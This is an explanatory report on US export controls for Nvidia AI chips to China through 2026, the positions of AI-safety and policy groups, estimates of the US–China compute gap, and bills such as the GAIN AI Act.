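# AI safety organizations' stance on Nvidia and chip export controls

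## The chips, the export rules and the groups in the dispute

Nvidia is the American company that designs most of the world's chips for artificial intelligence. Since 2025 it has pressed the US government to let it sell advanced chips to China, while a loose group of organizations worried about the dangers of advanced AI has pressed for tighter limits. By late November 2026, after Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, lawmakers in both parties were calling for stricter export rules, as Nash reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026).

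### Compute, licenses and three chips

"Compute" is the field's term for the computing power that goes into AI models. Developers need it for training, when a model learns from very large amounts of data, and for inference, when the finished model answers users. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to both. AI chips, most of which descend from the graphics processors Nvidia made for computer games, perform enormous numbers of calculations at the same time. Only a few companies can manufacture these chips, which also need a scarce kind of fast memory, as ABC News explains in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

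That scarcity gives the US government its leverage. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design the leading chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, with machinery from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. China's chipmakers trail in design, but *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), a legal overview, argues that their more serious problem is that they cannot make enough advanced chips for the country's AI companies.

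An export control is a legal limit on sending goods or technology abroad. It is seldom a flat ban. Usually the seller must apply for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can justify an exception, while "case-by-case review" leaves the decision open. Congress can also write export rules into law, most often through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Because the NDAA passes nearly every year, it attracts provisions that might stall on their own.

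Most of the argument has been about three Nvidia products.

- The H20 is a chip that Nvidia designed for China, with its performance held just under the limits then in force.
- The H200 is far more powerful. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and came out in March 2024, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.
- Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and its chips (the B100 to the B300) are more capable again. The US government has not opened the Chinese market to them.

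The H20, the weakest of the three chips, was weak mainly at training. Nvidia slowed its calculations to satisfy the rules but gave it a lot of fast memory, which matters greatly for inference. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, emphasized this in 2025. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s* cited experts who rated the H20 well above the H100, a Hopper chip already banned from China, for inference.

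### The government's decisions from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to export certain advanced computing chips to China. The rule applied to chips that met numerical thresholds, so Nvidia made chips that fell just short of them. The government tightened the thresholds a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world and capped how much AI computing power many countries could import. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. No rule of comparable scope has replaced it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told a House committee in July 2026, "I don't think the rule is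 worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

In its first big decision on China, the Trump administration imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025, which in practice stopped sales. By then Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth, according to ARI. In July the administration let sales resume, but the Chinese government then told its companies not to buy. It cited security concerns, though Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and hold out for something better. By September 2025 Chinese regulators had barred the country's largest technology companies from buying any of Nvidia's AI chips, including a newer model Nvidia designed to comply with the US rules, according to a Financial Times report that Axios summarized in *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from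 China* (2025).

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. Trump called the payment a tariff, but critics have questioned whether it is lawful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Tom's Hardware notes in *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* that sellers must route each chip through the United States on its way to China, where customs and Commerce Department inspectors can check it before it leaves the US.

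David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, supplied the rationale for the change, arguing that running Chinese AI on American chips would preserve some US leverage and keep the revenue with American companies, while blocking those chips would protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from American competition. The strength of this argument depends partly on how many chips Huawei can make. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, a newsletter issue from that week, reported that the White House had relied on an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce several million of its 910C chips in 2026, significantly more than industry experts forecast.

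The formal rule followed on January 13, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers to keep out the military, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Shipments of each model to China could not exceed half of that model's US sales. Khawam puts this limit at the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone could verify the buyers' promises,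 because a company can redirect chips once they are inside China.

All these rules concerned chips that cross into China. A Chinese company could also have a subsidiary abroad buy the chips, or rent time on someone else's machines in a region such as Southeast Asia. Commerce issued guidance on overseas subsidiaries on May 31, 2026, which angered people who wanted the gap closed. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, asked Kessler in July why the guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a license should report the violation themselves. A rule on renting took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by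 the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

By the end of 2026, the US government had opened a legal route for the H200 into China, but it was closing off Chinese companies' access to better chips outside the country.

### How many H200s the government licensed, and how many shipped

The best evidence on licenses comes from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. They show approvals for 879,868 chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). A Reuters story, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips.

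It is tempting to read that total as a count of H200s, and it isn't one. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down the larger entries. Nvidia received approval for 75,000 chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which comes to 272,000. AMD's entries in the same list, for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the companies DiDi and Kuaishou, come to 300,000. At least a third of the approved chips were therefore AMD's. (The total also happens to lie close to Khawam's estimate of what the 50% ceiling would allow. The two figures measure different things.)

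Far fewer chips shipped. On February 24, 2026, a Commerce Department enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May the number was still zero, although about ten Chinese companies had clearance, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. The House records, in tables dated May 11, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Kessler said in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s and that several other companies were due similar amounts, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026).

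Most of these reports differ because they describe different months, but two conflicts remain. TechRepublic puts the US limit at 100,000 chips per buyer, while The Decoder puts it at 75,000, and the House records support the lower number. Accounts also differ on who held up the deliveries. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, blamed the Chinese government, which reviews each order and has told companies to keep most of their American chips in Hong Kong, where power and space are short. Khawam attributes part of the delay to the strict terms of the US licenses.

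Together, the reports indicate that 20,000 or somewhat more licensed H200s were delivered, while the US had approved 150,000 Nvidia chips for those two buyers alone. The total may not grow, because Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then its interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company would ship no more licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts, as Caixin reported in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). These figures exclude smuggled chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to Congress in early December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China and said that the company had not known.

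### Who the groups are

The organizations arguing for tighter limits do different kinds of work, and only some would name AI safety as their main purpose.

Two of the groups are advocacy organizations that openly work to change policy. ARI, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, describes itself as a nonprofit "dedicated to policy advocacy in the public interest", with a focus on emerging technologies such as AI. It is a safety organization only in a loose sense, because catastrophic risk is just one of its several concerns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund fits the label much better. It is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose stated mission is to reduce society-scale risks from AI. The center is best known for a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction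 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Transformer is a news outlet that calls itself a "weekly briefing of what matters in AI". Its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that also places journalists in other newsrooms. Most of each issue consists of short, straightforward news items, but the lead item is often an opinion piece by the editor, Shakeel Hashim, who takes the risks of advanced AI seriously and has repeatedly argued for export controls. Transformer's writing on this dispute is therefore likely to have a viewpoint, but it isn't a lobbying organization and has no members or clients to represent.

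The researchers who study compute are harder to classify. Lennart Heim, who worked on the subject at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and then at the RAND Corporation, has done as much as anyone to establish it as a field of study. GovAI describes its purpose as helping humanity through the transition to a world with advanced AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a think tank concerned with the risks and security implications of the same transition. Both are reasonably close to being safety organizations, although they produce research and do not run campaigns. The Institute for Progress is much further from being one, as an innovation policy think tank whose stated aim is to speed up and shape scientific and technological progress. CNAS, which is also further away, presents itself as a bipartisan developer of national security and defense policy. Staff at these last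 two have written in favor of strict chip controls, using arguments that do not depend on any view about AI escaping human control.

The coalition supporting restrictions also includes conservative foreign-policy organizations and Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with the Chinese companies that would receive the chips. Khawam points out that commercial interest divides the industry, since chipmakers profit from sales to China and AI developers do not.

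The groups also disagree about what the controls are for. When ARI welcomed the H20 restriction in April 2025, its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, argued that the United States should not sell Chinese companies "the exact thing they need to build out AI infrastructure" if it wanted to lead the world in AI. Hashim criticized the H200 decision just as harshly that December, and in July 2026 he still wanted the US government to slow Chinese AI development. But in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, he wrote that the ultimate goal should be an agreement between the two governments, because neither wants certain AI capabilities to spread.

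## The argument from chip exports to AGI risk

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring who has how much computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, sets out the standard case for it. Chips are easier to control than the other things AI depends on because they are physical objects. Officials can count them and stop them at a border, and a data center that holds tens of thousands of them is hard to hide. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy, and skilled people can take what they know to a new employer.

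Very few companies make AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Only about one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip, so controls on these could leave almost all of the chip trade unaffected.

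All this makes chips a convenient thing to control. It doesn't follow that selling them to China raises AGI risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and AGI risk is the risk that such AI escapes human control, that someone uses it for mass harm, or that developers build it carelessly in a race. To get from chips to AGI risk, one has to accept five claims:

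1. The most capable models need very large amounts of compute.
2. The US government can keep chips away from Chinese developers.
3. China cannot soon make enough good chips of its own.
4. Slower progress in China lowers AGI risk.
5. The United States would use its lead to make AI safer.

The safety argument for export controls depends on the claims about risk and American restraint, which have the least evidence behind them. Someone who only wants the United States to stay ahead can ignore those claims.

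### Whether the best models need so much compute

Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that the compute used to train the most capable AI models has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. Chinese developers also want more compute. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on chip shipments, not money (quoted in Hashim, 2025, *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*).

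Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has historically fallen by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a Chinese developer could match today's best American model in two years with a ninth of the compute.

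Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the usual reply in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that American developers get the same savings and use them to build better models instead of cheaper ones, so the leader has a new model by the time a follower matches the old one.

If the leader's compute grows 4.2-fold and everyone's algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the frontier advances 12.6-fold a year. A country with 1/R of the leader's compute then trails by roughly log R ÷ log 12.6 years. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the current ratio of US to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, which gives a lag of roughly 10 to 12 months.

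The real lag looks shorter. Scher and colleagues estimated it at around six months in 2025, and in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found openly released models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, according to Transformer. This may be because Chinese developers have more chips than official trade figures suggest, learn from American models, or concentrate their compute better. A country's total compute is also a poor proxy for how much one company can put into one model. Still, the calculation shows why even a tenfold gap in hardware means a lag of months rather than decades.

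Kimi K3, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July 2026, is the best-known evidence that compute matters less than supporters of export controls think. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that K3 approached the performance of leading US systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. Moonshot conceded that K3 was not at the frontier.

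It is also unclear how limited those resources were. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used more of them in Thailand. He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Jensen Huang disagreed with the White House, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026). If Kratsios is right, K3 is evidence that the controls are leaky, but it is little evidence of whether a developer can do without American chips.

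Moonshot hasn't behaved as if it could. It wanted its next major model, K4, to be significantly larger and was looking for more Blackwell chips, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. K3 can't settle the question, because Moonshot released it before the United States restricted the renting of chips abroad.

### Whether the US can deny access

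The November 2026 rule on chip rentals is the closest thing to a test. It limits rentals and requires licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Within days, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

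Moonshot reportedly expects that losing its overseas chips could increase the time between its model releases from six months to 12 or longer, and its competitor Z.AI may delay a model due in November until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). These predictions were made within weeks of the rule, but they come from the side the rule would hurt, and doubling the release interval would be a large effect.

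Skeptics doubt that export controls will deny China AI compute for long. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because soaring demand makes the controls hard to enforce. Erich Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

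That is a lot of leakage, but the figure partly reflects a gap in the rules, because renting was generally legal until November as long as the chips' owner wasn't Chinese. McGuire points out another gap that remains, which is that the rules do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Belfield adds that past leakage may matter less over time because chips go out of date within a few years, so a developer needs a steady supply of new ones rather than a stockpile.

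### What China can make, and what three million H200s would add

McGuire has made the most detailed public estimate of whether China could replace the chips it is denied. According to his comparison of Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's chips for 2026 were due to be slightly weaker than the one it already sold.

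Huawei's answer is to make more chips. McGuire therefore multiplied each company's output by the performance of its chips. His high case for Huawei assumes production at twice the top public estimates:

| Year | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
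| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

McGuire then asked what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. They would account for about 9% of the computing power that Nvidia produces that year. Added to Huawei's 4%, they would bring China's new supply to 13%, a little more than triple what it could make alone. He concluded that China could not otherwise reach that level until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally and each put its share in a single data center, each data center would be nearly three times the size of xAI's Colossus, the largest then operating.

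Smaller numbers of chips would matter to a single developer. According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 had in March 2026, and with 100,000 it could in theory serve over 800 million users a month.

In the rough calculation above, tripling China's compute would cut its lag by five to six months, provided the sales kept pace in later years. If smuggled and rented chips already double what China has, as Grunewald's estimate suggests, the same H200s would only double the total again, and the lag would shrink by three to four months. The stakes of the H200 decision were probably of this order of magnitude.

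Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, far fewer than the three million in McGuire's scenario. Even the January rule would not have allowed that many. AI Frontiers puts the rule's ceiling at up to two million, more than twice Khawam's estimate.

McGuire's estimates rely on advertised performance and cover only Nvidia and Huawei. He argues that both choices make China look stronger relative to the United States than it is, and the details he gives support him. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Including Google's chips would add about a third to Nvidia's total, while including those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would add about an eighth to Huawei's.

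A shortage of memory may limit Huawei's output further. In September 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis expected China's main memory maker to produce enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, according to Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes two million chips that year.

On the other side, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips were coming to dominate China's market. But Nvidia could barely sell there, and a large share of a market short of chips may still be very little compute.

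A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on transformative AI arriving soon. McGuire's production forecasts stop at 2027. If transformative AI is a decade or more away, China may become self-sufficient in chips first, and the controls will have sped this up, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *US export controls on AI and semiconductors* warns. Hashim conceded a similar point in August 2025, writing that if David Sacks was right to expect no transformative AI anytime soon, the controls might not make much sense, because the economic case for them is weak.

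### Whether a slower China lowers the risk

Hashim feared that AGI was close and that China might reach it first. In the same article, he conceded that it is debatable whether slowing Chinese AI is good at all. People who think slowing it would make the world safer have offered three reasons.

One argument for export controls is that they could give developers more time. A developer with a lead can delay a model or stop to test it without losing its lead to a competitor. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead.

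The value of a few extra months of lead depends on how much time safety work takes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the kind of safety testing now under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training. A lead of a few days would make up for that. Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligent AI safe could take decades, and that a US pause on its own might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If either view is right, a few extra months make little difference. They matter a great deal if the useful work takes months, which is possible, but nobody has shown that it does.

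Export controls would also matter more if AI speeds up its own development. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats this prospect, known as recursive self-improvement, as central to the debate over controls. A small lead could then grow quickly, and so could the temptation to press ahead instead of using the lead to take more care.

Another reason to control chip exports is to limit how many people have dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this case. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They want governments to track AI chips much as they track fissile material, chiefly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. For China, they rely on deterrence. They argue that any state close to dominating AI should expect its rivals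 to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. On that view, a very large American lead is itself dangerous, though people sometimes misread the paper as a plan for American dominance.

This reason is stronger for now because Chinese companies tend to publish their models. Moonshot, for example, planned to release K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could run it. Hashim expects this practice to end. He argued in July 2026 that Chinese models would probably reach a dangerous level within six months, and that the Chinese government would then want to keep them closed for the same reasons as the American government. If so, slowing China would keep such models only from the Chinese government and Chinese companies, rather than from the whole world.

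Finally, chips might help secure an agreement, since China wants them and the United States could offer access in return for verified limits. In his July column, Hashim bases his hope for an agreement on the interests the two governments share and on a speech in which Xi Jinping had just emphasized the need to tackle AI risks, including loss of control. He doesn't say that slowing China would help bring the agreement about. Pressure on China could also work against a deal. Yu describes the quarrel over K3 as a threat to US–China cooperation on AI.

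Some people who take extinction risk seriously favor easing chip controls. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler argues in *alesziegler's quick takes* that if superintelligence is near, the right response is an immediate international pause, but competition prevents one. Each side would prefer that everyone stop, but keeps going because it expects the other to. The most important competition is plausibly between the United States and China, and easing the controls would make it somewhat less intense. A related objection is that governments normally reserve such measures for pariah states, so using them on China gives Chinese leaders less reason to avoid acts, such as starting a war, that would make their country a pariah.

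Taiwan makes the argument more urgent. Lawfare notes that virtually all advanced AI chips come from the island, and people have long thought this protected it, since an invasion would disrupt everyone's supply. If China cannot buy the chips, it has less to lose by invading. If its leaders also believe that AI will decide the balance of power and that the United States is winning, they have a reason to attack soon. Selling China chips would weaken both motives. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race raises the risk of a US–China conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

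The usual reply is that China's claim to Taiwan rests on ideology and public sentiment and is much older than the chip controls, so a few shipments of H200s would hardly change its plans. It is also not obvious that a closer race would be calmer. With more chips, China would be nearer to the frontier, and American companies might feel less able to slow down. Neither side has quantified these effects. The danger over Taiwan is a real drawback to weigh against a gain of a few months, but its size is unknown.

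Hashim and alesziegler also disagree about timing. Hashim, who fears China building AGI first, thinks the controls make sense mainly if AGI is close. But alesziegler, who fears anyone building superintelligence, thinks the case for the controls is stronger if it is a century away.

### Whether the US would use a lead for safety

Amodei's buffer only helps if American developers use it. Chip controls do nothing to slow the competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose closest rivals are also American. Amodei, whose company benefits from keeping Chinese competitors short of chips, expects a common legal framework to restrain that competition.

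Hashim's January 2026 Transformer article, *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, criticized Amodei's framework for regulating AI, not his position on chips. Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, yet proposed to start with laws requiring companies to be transparent and to add binding rules later. California's transparency law, SB 53, passed almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, and Hashim asked why anyone should expect tougher rules in less than one year. The same problem applies to using a lead over China to regulate AI. If the lead is under a year and a law takes three years to pass, the lead will end before the law is in place.

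There are some signs that the United States would use a lead in AI for safety. Hashim observed in July 2026 that even very deregulatory governments become more willing to regulate AI once it threatens national security. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would screen advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Without a body like this to direct the lead toward safety, the claim that the United States would use it that way is mostly a hope.

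### Limits that would bind every country

Several proposals try to avoid depending on American restraint. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import large quantities of advanced chips only if an international agency had verified that they regulate their most powerful AI. China could therefore regain access by complying, which the existing controls do not allow. Belfield nonetheless thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, because of general hostility between the US and China, fears of Chinese espionage and China's resentment of the chip controls.

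MIRI's draft treaty goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Export controls would remain, but mainly against countries that refused to join. The treaty would also restrict research, because algorithms keep improving. Without those restrictions, the limit would have to fall by a factor of three each year, and inspectors would eventually have to consider home computers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which proposes a design for a global "pause button", suggests handling the same problem by having an expert panel regularly revise the threshold.

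All these plans need a way for governments that distrust each other to check what chips are doing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose building the check into the hardware. For instance, each device could have two security processors, one from each bloc, that would shut the device down if their outputs disagreed.

Supporters of a treaty dislike chip sales, whichever country is ahead, because inspectors would have to find every large stock of chips already in the world. Scher and colleagues warn that this gets harder as the hardware spreads. But under their treaty, the United States would also give up the lead that most advocates of export controls want to protect, and Scher's group acknowledges that neither the American nor the Chinese government is yet worried enough to sign it.

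## The bills the groups supported and the case they made to Congress

The bills that safety groups have backed in Congress are ordinary export legislation, far more modest than a treaty. They differ mainly in which of China's sources of computing power they would cut off.

| Bill | What it would do | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to countries of concern | Licensed sales, while chips are scarce |
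| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to countries of concern for a fixed period and give Congress a role in licenses for weaker ones | Licensed sales |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check that exported chips are where they should be | Smuggling |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report smuggling | Smuggling |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control the use of chips over the internet | Renting chips abroad |
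| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines | Chips made in China |

ARI has endorsed most of these. It campaigned for the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* lists OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act among the bills ARI supported as of July 2026. Rocco's *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports* also reports ARI's support for the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and a White House request for $215 million more for BIS, the office that enforces the controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has supported the Chip Security Act.

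In its announcement about BIS, ARI also says that public opinion "strongly supports this approach", but the poll results it cites aren't about chips. They show that 75% of Americans want meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, and that 76% worry about AI-enabled government surveillance.

### How the GAIN AI Act's queue would have worked

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted GAIN in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The text in the Congressional Record would have required a company to publish the price and quantity of a deal before selling advanced chips to China. American buyers would then have had at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the seller would have had to give them priority.

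The seller would also have had to certify that no American customer was already waiting for the same or a comparable chip, that it could not foresee the export causing such a backlog or reducing production for American buyers, and that foreign buyers were not getting better terms. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse the license without this certification.

The bill covered chips as weak as the H20, because it applied to any AI chip that could move at least 1,400 gigabytes of data per second to and from its memory, and the H20 moves about 4,000. A non-binding "sense of Congress" in the bill said that US policy should be to deny licenses outright for chips above a much higher threshold. The H200 exceeds that threshold several times over.

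### The letter of September 9, 2025

ARI's main case for GAIN is a letter to the Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote with American Compass, a conservative economic think tank. Brad Carson and Oren Cass, who lead the two organizations, signed it. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Advanced chips are scarce, and smaller American buyers wait longest for them.
2. Chips for China use the same memory, packaging lines and other scarce inputs as chips for Americans.
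3. Selling more chips to China therefore leaves fewer for American companies and universities.
4. If chips are not scarce after all, Nvidia can serve its American customers and then export the rest, so the rule costs it nothing.

Much of the evidence for a chip shortage was already old. The signers report that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about a year ahead, and they cite analysts who expected limited packaging capacity to keep constraining supply through 2028. Their best recent evidence is a remark Jensen Huang made to investors that August: "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out."

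Nvidia replied that it never deprives American customers in order to serve the rest of the world. In a statement at the start of September, it had also disputed that reading of Huang's remark. It said that cloud companies had rented out all the H100s and H200s they had online, but that Nvidia had enough to fill every new order and that selling H20s did not reduce its supply of other products.

This answer is fair for the H100 and H200, because the letter conflates a shortage of chips to rent with a shortage of chips to buy. It is weaker for Blackwell. If an H20 uses memory or packaging that could have gone into a Blackwell chip, someone waiting for Blackwell loses out even though Nvidia has plenty of H100s. Nvidia denied that this happened. Knowing how many Blackwell chips a batch of H20s displaces would settle the matter, but neither side gave that number.

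The last step of the letter doesn't quite succeed, though it is the cleverest part because it seems to work whichever side is right about supply. Even if chips were plentiful, the bill would have made Nvidia reveal the terms of its Chinese deals, wait about three weeks before completing each one and charge Chinese customers no less than American ones. Nvidia would also have had to vouch for the future effects of each sale, with penalties for misrepresentation. These costs are real but small next to the value of the Chinese market, so the signers could fairly have said only that the rule would cost Nvidia little if chips were plentiful.

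The letter also cites reports that smugglers took at least $1 billion of high-end Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. The smuggling shows strong Chinese demand, but it isn't a reason to pass GAIN, since smugglers don't apply for licenses.

### Whether GAIN covered allies

The signers told senators that GAIN placed "no restrictions" on exporting advanced chips to US partners and allies. Critics said it did, and Tom's Hardware reported that American buyers would come ahead of buyers in other countries, "including allies". The text submitted in September does not fully support either account.

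The queue applied only to sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and to "countries of concern". The bill defined these as countries that host, or intend to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. Buyers in countries such as Germany and Japan would not have had to wait behind American buyers.

But a separate clause required a license to send advanced chips anywhere except to countries on three lists of trusted destinations in the export regulations. The lists include most of NATO, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and Singapore. They leave out the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where chip exports already needed licenses, as well as Thailand and the Philippines, which are US treaty allies. The definition of a country of concern could also have caught some partners, such as Djibouti, which hosts both an American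 and a Chinese military base.

ARI was therefore right about the queue and about the closest allies, but "no restrictions" was too strong.

### What the case for GAIN left out

The letter calls chips the "jet fuel" of American innovation. It appeals to national security and does not mention AGI, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk from AI. The same is true of ARI's account of another letter, which supporters of GAIN sent to congressional leaders the week Trump met Xi Jinping. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* names among the signers Cass, Carson, Chris McGuire (whose estimates of China's chip deficit appear above) and former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger. Carson summarized the policy as "sell the chips to U.S. labs first".

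One can accept all of this without thinking AI is dangerous. Someone worried about AGI risk has only a modest reason to want a queue, because it moves some chips from Chinese developers to American ones without reducing the number in the world. That helps only if a larger American lead makes AI safer.

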